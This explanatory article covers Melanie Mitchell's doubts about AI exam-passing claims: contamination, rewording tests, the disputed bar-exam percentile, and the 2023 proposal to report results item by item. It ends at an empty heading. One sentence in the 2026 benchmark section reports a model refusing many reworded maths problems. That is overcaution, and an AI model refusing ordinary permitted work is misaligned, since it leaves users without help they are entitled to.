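# Melanie Mitchell on AI exam-passing claims and the reporting of AI test results

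## Why Mitchell doubted exam scores, and the MBA question she reworded

Between January and March 2023, university researchers and OpenAI reported that the company's large language models had passed exams meant for students of business, medicine and law. Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, first ran on a model called GPT-3.5. OpenAI released a stronger successor to that model, GPT-4, in March.

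The business exam drew the most attention. *Fortune* published Mollman's *ChatGPT passed a Wharton MBA exam and it's still in its infancy* (2023) on 21 January, and the business school's own outlet, Knowledge at Wharton, ran *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?* Semafor's *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)* listed a study in which ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. For *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) blind-graded ChatGPT's answers to four real law exams alongside their students' papers. Its answers averaged a C+, a low pass. In March OpenAI published high scores for GPT-4 on the bar exam and several other standardised tests.

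Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, who studies abstraction and analogy-making and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). (Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "model cards" proposal for documenting AI models, is a different researcher.)

On 9 February 2023 Melanie Mitchell published the first part of a two-part post on her Substack newsletter, "Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?" It discussed Aristo, an Allen Institute for AI system that in 2019 correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York science test for eighth-graders. The researchers had left out the other questions, so passing meant less for Aristo than for a pupil. Mitchell was blunter about the 2023 headlines. In a reply quoted in Nord University's *ChatGPT* (2023), she told Bloomberg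 News that ChatGPT had not got an MBA, and NBC News that it "did not even pass an exam".

### What a score assumes about the person who earned it

Examiners use a small sample of tasks to judge how well someone will do on tasks outside the exam. A medical licensing board uses multiple-choice questions because, in people, good answers go along with the other knowledge and skills a doctor needs.

In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a column for *Science*, Mitchell (2023) named two assumptions behind this inference. The first is that the candidate has not memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions. The second is that a candidate who answers correctly has understood something that will also apply in new situations. Both assumptions are usually safe for people, but Mitchell argued that neither is yet appropriate for a language model, so the same score supports a weaker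 conclusion. She called GPT-4's results impressive but disputed the inference from them to human-level intelligence.

People also cram for exams, and some high scorers turn out to be poor at the job. In a March 2023 podcast interview, Mitchell acknowledged that extrapolating from human scores is imperfect. But she said that some of it works, and that nobody had shown the same extrapolations to work for language models, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*, which is unrevised. Her host, Jim Rutt, had given GPT-3.5 a vocabulary test that doubles as a rough IQ test. It got 38 of 45 items right, which in a person would mean an IQ of about 119. The conversion relies on a correlation, found in people, between vocabulary and general ability. Mitchell replied that a system trained on so much language might score well on vocabulary without the correlation holding, and that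 only an experiment could tell.

Three kinds of trouble can break the inference, and each has a technical name.

Data contamination occurs when the text a model was trained on includes test questions or close variants of them. A contaminated score partly measures recall. Mitchell pointed out to Rutt that exam boards rewrite old questions from year to year. Even an unpublished exam may therefore have near-copies in circulation. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the test questions, but its method catches only exact matches.

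Robustness means still answering correctly when someone varies a question but tests the same concept. The best-known failure of robustness in language models is prompt sensitivity, where rewording a problem without changing it changes the model's answer. A student who can work out the speed of a train can usually work out the speed of a boat, but an examiner has to check whether a model can do the same.

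In shortcut learning, an AI system gets right answers by using accidental patterns in the test data instead of the intended concept. Mitchell's column gives two cases. One system classified skin tumours well from photographs, but an important cue was whether the photograph contained a ruler, because images of harmless growths tended not to have one. Another system reached human-level accuracy on a reasoning benchmark (a standard set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems) by relying on keywords that happened to be more common in correct answers. For instance, an answer choice containing the word "not" was more likely to be right. Neither system had seen the test items before, so a search for leaked questions would not have revealed the problem.

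### Terwiesch's five questions

The MBA claim illustrates all this well because the professor behind it published every question and answer. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT five questions from the final exam of his operations management course at the Wharton School and graded the answers himself.

The first question was to identify a bottleneck, the step in a process that has the lowest capacity and so limits the output of the whole process. For example, if a workshop can cut 60 chairs an hour, paint 40 and pack 50, it finishes 40 an hour, and faster cutting wouldn't change that. A second paint booth would raise output only to 50, because packing would then be the bottleneck.

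Terwiesch's version described an iron-ore plant with seven steps and gave some of the capacities only indirectly. One reactor held 200 tons and needed four hours to process them, so it handled 50 tons an hour, less than any other step. ChatGPT identified this bottleneck and explained it well, and Terwiesch gave it an A+. It earned a second A+ for calculating how much stock an antiques dealer must hold. The dealer sold $3 million of goods a year at four times their cost, so the goods sold each year cost $750,000. Stock turned over 1.5 times a year, so the dealer needed $500,000 of it on hand.

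The third question was about a plant that processes two kinds of cranberry: wet berries, which need drying, and dry ones, which do not. ChatGPT correctly named the dryer as the bottleneck, but it put the capacity of the unloading docks at 300 barrels an hour, when the true figure is 2,812.5. By ChatGPT's figure, the docks would have been the bottleneck, since the dryer can handle 600. It also ignored the difference between wet and dry berries. A grader who checked only the final answer would have marked it correct. Terwiesch, who read the working, gave it a C, and a B- after he prompted it to keep the two kinds of berry separate.

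The fourth question asked how long voters would queue for a voting machine. With ten voters an hour arriving at random and five minutes each on average, the machine is busy five-sixths of the time, and the standard formula gives

5 × (5/6) ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 25 minutes.

ChatGPT answered 50 minutes per hour, which makes no sense as a waiting time. Terwiesch told it to use queueing theory, and it chose a formula but didn't reach an answer. When he asked it to try again, it gave 30 minutes, which mistakenly included the time spent voting. He graded the first answer in the C range and the last a B. The next day he asked the original question again without the hint, and ChatGPT answered correctly on the first try. He wondered whether it had learned from him or he had been lucky. Luck is more likely, because these systems generate answers partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ones.

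The last question, on a Japanese stock control system called kanban, got the third A+. ChatGPT had agreed with a statement that Terwiesch wrote as a trap, but it added the words "if implemented correctly", and he accepted the answer.

He graded the whole performance B to B-, just enough to pass the test that excused students from the course. The paper describes its method openly, but the study was much smaller than the headlines suggested. He chose the five questions and marked the answers alone, knowing they came from the machine, and he coached it on two of them. Choi and colleagues used 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essays, and their graders did not know which answers came from the machine.

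### The reworded question

Mitchell took one of the three questions that had earned an A+ and wrote another that tested the same concept in different words. She told Rutt that only the scenario had changed. She reported in *Science* that ChatGPT's response to the new question was incoherent. If ChatGPT had earned the A+ by understanding the concept, the change should not have mattered.

Mitchell also gave GPT-4 a variant of a physical reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had offered as evidence that the model "attains a form of general intelligence". GPT-4 failed the variant badly.

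A reader soon put Mitchell's MBA prompt to GPT-4 in a brief experiment and reported a correct answer every time. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had added such rewordings to GPT-4's training data, which nobody outside the company could check. The first reader's result does not contradict Mitchell's, which came from GPT-3.5, but it suggests that this weakness was specific to that model and could disappear within weeks.

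Neither result is strong evidence. If ChatGPT would have answered the reworded question correctly nine times out of ten, a single try would still have had a one-in-ten chance of failing. If GPT-4's true success rate on it was only 55%, it would still have given five correct answers in a row about one time in twenty. Answers do vary this way, since Terwiesch's queueing question got a wrong answer one day and a right one the next with no change in wording. To show that the wording caused a failure, an experimenter has to give the model both versions many times, compare the success rates, and check with human volunteers that the new version is no harder than the old. Even then, results on one question are weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

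In her column, Mitchell takes up a suggestion from the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who compared AI systems with young children, whose minds are also unfamiliar and whom developmental psychologists have long experience of testing. Frank wanted tests to include several variations of every item and systematic variations on the underlying concept. Mitchell's example of such testing done well concerned "theory of mind", the ability to understand what other people believe. GPT-4 had solved nearly all of 40 tasks that psychologists use with children. A follow-up study ran controlled variations on the same tasks and concluded that GPT-4 and other models were relying on "shallow heuristics".

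### Altered analogy puzzles

Mitchell later ran her own controlled test, using analogy puzzles. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle, and concluded that it could reason by analogy without having been trained to. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated three of the four kinds of puzzle from that study, then altered the puzzles to test the same reasoning in forms unlikely to appear in a model's training data. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several hundred people recruited online.

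One kind of puzzle uses strings of letters. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people say *i j k m*. Lewis and Mitchell printed a made-up alphabet above the puzzle, with between 2 and 20 letters out of their usual order, or with symbols in place of letters. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Human accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell, and it fell most with symbols. GPT-4 could still give the next or previous letter in these alphabets at least 97% of the time, so the alphabets themselves were not the difficulty. People and models differed less on harder puzzles, because both did badly. With three extra complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 20%.

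The second kind is a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell to fill in. In the third, the solver picks which of two short stories is the better analogy to a given story. Lewis and Mitchell found the following accuracies (they did not run the story test on GPT-3.5).

| Puzzle | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, empty cell at bottom right (original) | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Grid, empty cell anywhere | 77% | 48% | 48% |
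| Grid, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | – | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | – | 72% |
| Stories, original wording, both orders | 78% | – | 86% |
| Stories, right answer paraphrased | 70% | – | 72% |

The grid puzzles are the strongest evidence for Mitchell's argument. Both models beat the human volunteers on the original puzzles, and those scores alone would suggest that the models reason better. Moving the empty cell lowered their scores by 33 points but didn't lower people's. Replacing the digits with symbols, which one might have expected to do more harm, made hardly any difference to the models or to people. So only some unfamiliar changes defeat these models, and it was hard to guess in advance which ones would. The paraphrased stories, which are the closest test to the reworded MBA question, are the weakest evidence.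 There were only 18 of them, people's scores fell too, and Lewis and Mitchell say they cannot tell whether GPT-4's larger drop is a real effect.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had meanwhile responded to an earlier version of the study, which covered only the letter puzzles. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which language models are known to do badly, so the models may have failed at counting rather than reasoning. When GPT-4 could write and run small programs to look up positions, it did about as well as people on these puzzles. Without the programs, it did significantly worse.

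This objection is serious, because a child who fails a puzzle they cannot read may still reason well. Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles need no counting, only a grasp of what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, and that the programs helped less when the task was to sort or repair a string. The comparison is also flawed because Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with programs usually reasoned at length in writing first. Some of the gain may have come from that written reasoning. Trouble counting letters also cannot explain the results on the grids, where GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine cases. A system built to continue text may cope better when the missing piece comes at the end of the text, in which case the position of the empty cell would be another obstacle besides the reasoning itself. But for someone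 who only wants to know whether a good score will carry over to slightly different problems, the reason for the failure matters less than the failure itself.

Mitchell said of the models that "if you poke them more, they don't hold up" in *Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*, the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the study's journal publication in February 2025.

### Rewording tests on newer models

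That finding applies to models from 2023 and earlier, given short prompts. Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several tests published in 2026 do include them, but with maths and programming problems instead of analogies.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from a hard American school mathematics competition in 13 ways. Some changes replaced words, for example by inserting "not not" or declaring that "most" now means "least". Others scrambled the text, by reversing the words or weaving two problems together, and told the model how to unscramble it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the changes, but Claude Opus 4.6, alone among the leading models, refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Five models that anyone can download did worse,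 with average accuracy falling by up to 54%. The word replacements are the changes most like Mitchell's, so on this test her complaint about wording mostly no longer applies to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the test cannot rule out memorised answers, because once a model has undone the alteration it faces the original competition problem, which has been public for a year or more and may well have been in its training data.

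*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to the experiment needed to follow up the MBA example. It expands 100 school maths problems into 4,473 variants and finds that models fail on quite different kinds of change. GPT-4o mini, for example, fails on changes of context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handles well. All four models tested are older or smaller ones, so the results don't show how the strongest systems of 2026 would perform.

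Typing errors still lower AI systems' scores even though, like rewordings, they leave the problem the same. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, the largest drop among the leading systems tested, and the extra reasoning made the effect worse.

The clearest modern counterpart to the grid puzzles is a programming test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models reason about short programs, first in their original form and then altered. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on the originals and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.10%. Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed the same on the altered programs, but GPT-5.2's fell to about 80%.

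## The bar and medical exams: seen questions and what a pass predicts

An impressive exam score can mislead in three ways. Someone may have calculated it unfairly, the model may have seen the questions during training, or a fair score on new questions may still be a poor guide to how well the model would do a lawyer's or doctor's work. People arguing about the 2023 results often didn't distinguish between these problems, but the evidence on each is different.

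### GPT-4's "top 10%" on the bar exam

American states license lawyers through a bar exam, and many use the same one, the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essay questions and two performance tests, in which candidates draft a legal memo from supplied materials. The multiple-choice questions are worth half of the 400 points, and the written work is worth the rest. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

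In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. For the multiple-choice part, they used official questions from past exams, ran each version of the prompt three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, against 68% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT. The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Two members of the team, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers together, using good answers released by state bars as a guide. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is usually a pass. Its total score across the exam was 297, against 213 for ChatGPT.

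OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's total bar exam score as 298 and described it as "around the top 10% of test takers", the claim that made headlines. OpenAI did not explain where this percentile came from, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles.

Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, looked for the source of the percentile claim. His paper, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, reports that one chart giving a figure near the 90th percentile comes from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the February exam failed the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. A score of 298 is above both medians, but it is higher than a much larger share of the February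 scores.

GPT-4's score of 298 falls to the 68th percentile against July candidates. They also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, so Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time takers as well. Nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' scores, so he assumed a bell curve around their average of 287.6 and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. His figures imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4 roughly 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

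His last comparison was with people who passed. He dropped everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, which removes about 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 had beaten all of them. Out of every 100 first-timers it beat 62, but only 31 of those 62 had passed, so its rank among the 69 who passed is

(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45%.

GPT-4 thus drops from the top tenth to slightly below the middle without a single answer changing. (Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, but his results give the 45th.)

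| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Which row to use depends on the claim. The bottom row is the relevant one for the claim that GPT-4 is better than most lawyers, but even that row may overstate GPT-4's relative ability, because people have little reason to score far above a pass. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez compared the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who only needs seven minutes may not train to run it in six.

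The low figures for written work matter most, since writing is closer to what lawyers do, but they are also the least certain. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got almost the same result, 75.6%, but he could not confirm the marks for the written answers in the same way. The graders had no official marking guide and no reported training as bar examiners, and they knew at first that the answers came from a machine. If the graders were too generous by nine points out of 200, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-timers on the written part to the 24th.

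He also found that changing only the prompt substantially affected GPT-4's multiple-choice score. It got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time test-takers, those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles.

Martínez assumed a bell curve and used Illinois charts from before the state adopted the uniform exam, so his numbers could easily be off by a few points. His main objection does not depend on the curve or the charts, because February candidates are a weaker group. He does not dispute that GPT-4 passed, and its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. By his method, GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, which is still a very large improvement.

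### Searching the training data for the questions

A correct percentile would still mean little if GPT-4 had already read the questions and their answers. OpenAI checked the training text for exam questions using a method called substring match. It removed everything except letters and numbers from both the questions and the training text, then picked three random 50-character stretches from each question. If any of them appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions.

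Suppose that a question reads: "Dana agreed in writing to sell her farm to Lee for $300,000, then refused to hand over the deed. Can Lee force the sale?" One possible 50-character stretch is

DanaagreedinwritingtosellherfarmtoLeefor300000then

Now suppose that the training text contains the same question, but about Ruth, Omar and $450,000, followed by a model answer. The law and the answer are the same, but the longest stretch of text that the two versions share is 35 characters, so the search finds no match. Real bar questions are longer, so changing the names might leave 50 characters intact somewhere, but a full paraphrase would not.

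OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could make the search miss a match. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter on exaggerated claims about AI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the search "superficial and sloppy". They pointed out that methods for comparing the meaning of two texts were readily available.

OpenAI's search flagged none of the bar questions. It flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test, but GPT-4's estimated score was higher on the remaining questions (169) than on the full test (163). On an English literature exam for high-school students, the search flagged 92% of the questions, but GPT-4 got only 2 out of 5. Having seen a question therefore did not guarantee a good answer, especially when the answer was an essay. The search's flaws make these comparisons less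 reassuring. When it misses paraphrases, some questions counted as new are not new, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

The best evidence that GPT-4 memorised some test material comes from programming. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a test by Horace He that used problems from Codeforces, a website that runs coding contests and dates every problem. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Its training cutoff, the date after which OpenAI collected almost no text for it, was September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different parts of that year. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder in a week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title,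 although it had no internet access.

Unlike old contest problems, which are free to read online, the multiple-choice bar questions that Katz and colleagues used were sold by the exam's publisher. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the bar questions by date, so they could not repeat the experiment with them. They guessed in a footnote that the bar exam was newer than the cutoff, but only the written questions, from July 2022, were.

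GPT-4 ranked higher on the old multiple-choice questions than on the newer written ones. Memorising some of the old questions could explain this, but so could being worse at essays, and its results on other writing exams suggest that it was. The performance tests are evidence against memorisation. They are set in imaginary states, and candidates must apply the law in the file even where it contradicts real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this, but it scored 4.2 out of 6. The coding evidence makes contamination of the bar score plausible, especially in the multiple-choice half, but does not establish it.

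### Old, reworded and new medical questions

The first medical result also had a scoring problem. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, about 350 sample questions without images from the three stages of the US medical licensing exam. The pass mark is about 60%. On the questions in their original multiple-choice form, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three stages. Those figures exclude answers that the physicians marking them judged indeterminate. If those answers are included and given no marks, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%. A student who gives no clear answer gets no mark, so the lower figures are the fairer comparison. By those figures, ChatGPT failed all three stages, two of them narrowly.

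Kung and colleagues argued that the questions, which the examiners released in June 2022, could not have been in ChatGPT's training data. They spot-checked that Google had not indexed the answers before that year. The check makes exact copies unlikely but, like OpenAI's search, would miss an older question on the same point in different words. Another team reported in *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* that ChatGPT got 57.7% of 3,000 questions from a study platform right, so the first result was not a fluke of one question set.

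Researchers at Swansea University later ran a test similar to Mitchell's reworded MBA question, but on a larger scale. In *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*, Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, on a 100-question practice paper for the British licensing exam. Three people independently rewrote each question, changing as much as possible except the medical knowledge it tested. GPT-4o got 94 of the originals right, and 93, 91 and 95 of the three sets of rewrites. The team also wrote 62 new questions, and GPT-4o answered 60 correctly.

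Rewriting the questions did not lower GPT-4o's score, which it should have done if the model had been repeating stored answers. The new questions are slightly weaker evidence, because no students took them for comparison and GPT-4o did better on them than on the official papers, which suggests that they were easier.

GPT-4o's one clear failure was with labelled pictures. It got 2 out of 14 questions right when the answer options were letters pointing to parts of an image, but 13 out of 14 when the same options were written out. For example, it could identify which part of the brain was damaged from a description of the patient, but could not find that part on the picture. This is a gap in ability that has nothing to do with having seen the questions.

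A Stanford study found evidence to the contrary. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The researchers gave both versions to six models and asked for step-by-step reasoning. All six did worse on the altered version. Of the two reasoning models, China's DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 93% to 84% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B, an older kind of model from Meta, dropped from 81% to 43%.

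Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers more than on medical reasoning. But the altered questions may just be harder. To choose "none of the other answers", candidates must be confident that every other option is wrong, whereas on the original they only need to see which option looks best. Students might well lose marks too, but the study did not test any. Guides to writing exam questions advise against this kind of option.

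Both results can be true, because GPT-4o could still choose the correct answer from the list in Newton's rewrites, whereas Bedi's questions had removed it. A model could answer many medical questions correctly, however they were worded, and still be too ready to choose the most plausible option listed. That would be worrying in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be among those suggested.

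Newer models get almost all the questions right on this kind of exam. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, published in February 2026, tested four models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's national medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. The other three models did significantly worse on questions with images than on those without, while Gemini did about equally well on both. The totals combine an exam that had been public for years with a recent one, so they don't show how much the models relied on memory, but they leave little doubt that the models of 2025 could pass.

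### A proof that no model could have memorised

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians had tried for 35 years without finding a proof, so the models could not have recalled one from their training text.

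The models will have learned many standard techniques from their training text, as mathematicians learn them from papers. But combining techniques into a proof that nobody had found is what people usually mean by solving a problem rather than remembering its solution. Anyone who explained the 2023 exam results by saying that language models can only repeat their training data now needs another explanation.

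It does not follow that the 2023 scores were unaffected by seen questions. OpenAI's 2026 models are far more capable than GPT-4, so their abilities are no evidence of how GPT-4 answered a question about contracts. A model that can solve new problems can also memorise old ones, and even a strong student will get a higher mark if she has seen the paper in advance. The only remedy for exams built from old questions is still to write new ones, as Newton and colleagues did.

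The proof is itself a piece of mathematical research, so nobody uses it to predict whether a model can do such research. An exam pass, however, is useful only as a prediction, so it needs separate evidence that the prediction holds.

### From passing an exam to doing the job

Some promoters of the bar result took that prediction for granted. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved AI could do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Katz told a reporter, "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se". He valued it as an illustration of some tasks that lawyers do, according to Wilkins's *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*. His paper recommends that people keep checking the output, since GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts.

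Narayanan and Kapoor thought the exam was a bad illustration. Professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is easy to test, and too little to practical skill, which is hard to test. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so this bias favours them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their own work, instead of comparing chatbots with professionals on tests.

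The medical study closest to this looked at the patients' side of the conversation, not the doctors'. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to see a family doctor or call an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

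The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. Users often left out important details and did not always take up the models' correct suggestions.

The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The trial also does not show how a doctor would have done with the same help. But the models clearly had the knowledge that medical exams test, and the people who needed it did not get it. Even careful checks for contamination and of percentiles would not have revealed this problem.

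Mitchell made a more general argument about benchmarks in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026. The title is a common term for the uneven abilities of AI systems, which can do very well on one problem and fail on another that people would consider similar. She accepts that these systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she argues that success on benchmarks "rarely predicts an AI system's actual capabilities in the real world", and that forecasts about jobs go wrong because they start from benchmarks.

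Her example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Ten years later, she writes, AI had not replaced any radiologists, and there was a shortage of them. This is good evidence against the forecast but weaker evidence about benchmarks, since a hospital's need for radiologists depends on much more than how accurately a program reads scans.

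Mitchell's stronger point is that benchmarks test separate tasks, such as classifying an image or writing code to a specification, while most jobs also require people to understand how their tasks fit together and to adapt when something unexpected happens. The local smoothing proof, which came four months after her essay, does not refute this. Proving a conjecture is extremely hard, but the problem has already been stated exactly and a computer can check the solution. A lawyer's client usually brings a problem that has not been stated exactly and whose solution a computer cannot check.

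## How AI test results should be reported: the 2023 Science proposal

Readers could check Terwiesch's grades, but OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 did not say which bar exam questions the model got wrong. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023), published in *Science* on 14 April, asked researchers and companies to publish test results in much more detail. Mitchell and her 15 co-authors objected that averages hide where a system fails and that researchers rarely release the results behind the averages.

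### What an average leaves out

In a benchmark test, an AI system gets a score for each item, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some tests score speed or quality instead. Researchers combine these instance-level results into an aggregate metric, usually the percentage correct. The aggregate makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't show how a system did on each item.

The article's main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, according to figures Burnell and colleagues take from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru.

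The average also depends on whose faces are in the test. Each row below shows a hypothetical test of the program on 1,000 faces from just those two groups. The program's error rate for each group stays the same, and only the mix of faces changes.

| Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 34.5 + 7.2 = 41.7 | 95.8% |
| 273 | 727 | 94.2 + 5.8 = 100 | 90.0% |
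| 500 | 500 | 172.5 + 4 = 176.5 | 82.4% |
| 900 | 100 | 310.5 + 0.8 = 311.3 | 68.9% |

The mix can even determine which of two programs looks better. A second program that was wrong about 12% of the people in each group would score 88% on any mix, which is lower than the first program's score in the first two rows and higher in the last two.

Averaging scores across different kinds of task also involves choosing how much each task counts, which readers seldom notice. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, has a leaderboard with one overall score for each model. In a simple average, a task about sports counts as much as one about cause and effect.

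In breast cancer screening, one AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found, and its developers could not easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, but one that also saw the results for individual cases would have a reason to use both.

Ryan Burnell, the lead author, applied the argument to the bar exam in an interview with VentureBeat. Even if GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile, which Martínez disputes, a law firm would not know which legal tasks it fails at, or whether those tasks are important or common. A model that gets 150 of 200 questions right might miss a quarter of the questions in every subject. Or it might miss mostly questions on contracts and property, so a criminal lawyer could find it useful but a property lawyer should avoid it.

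### The four guidelines

Without item-level results, outsiders must trust the published figure or pay to run the test again. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that testing 30 models on HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford, cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the others, even though two companies waived their charges.

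Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. The figure comes from a survey published in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence of how AI companies were behaving in 2023. The article has four guidelines:

1. Researchers should break down performance by every feature of the problems that affects it, or that they suspect might affect it, and explain how they calculated any averages.
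2. Benchmark designers should test specific abilities, vary the important features of the problems systematically, and label each item with its features.
3. Researchers should release every recorded result for each system on each item, such as success or failure, response time and the steps the system took.
4. They should also release information about each item, including its labels, so that other people can run new analyses.

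The first guideline depends on the second, because nobody can compare error rates by skin type unless the photographs are labelled by skin type. The other two guidelines let outsiders look for patterns that the original researchers didn't think of or would rather not find.

Researchers may hold results back because cleaning and documenting them earns little credit, and some fear that others will find flaws or publish the next analysis first. The article therefore proposes that journals and conferences ask for results for each test item and allow more space for breakdowns, and that funders require grant recipients to release their results. Each set of results could also have its own identifier, so that people who reuse it can cite whoever produced it.

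The article's main weakness is that it proposes only encouragement for companies, which build the most widely used models. Mitchell acknowledged in the Santa Fe Institute's announcement that changing publication practices would not be enough, and suggested that the next step might be regulatory approval, like that for medical products. Burnell told VentureBeat that companies such as OpenAI were probably right to think they needed secrecy to stay competitive. But he worried that they would hide failures and pick out flattering results.

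### What detailed reporting costs

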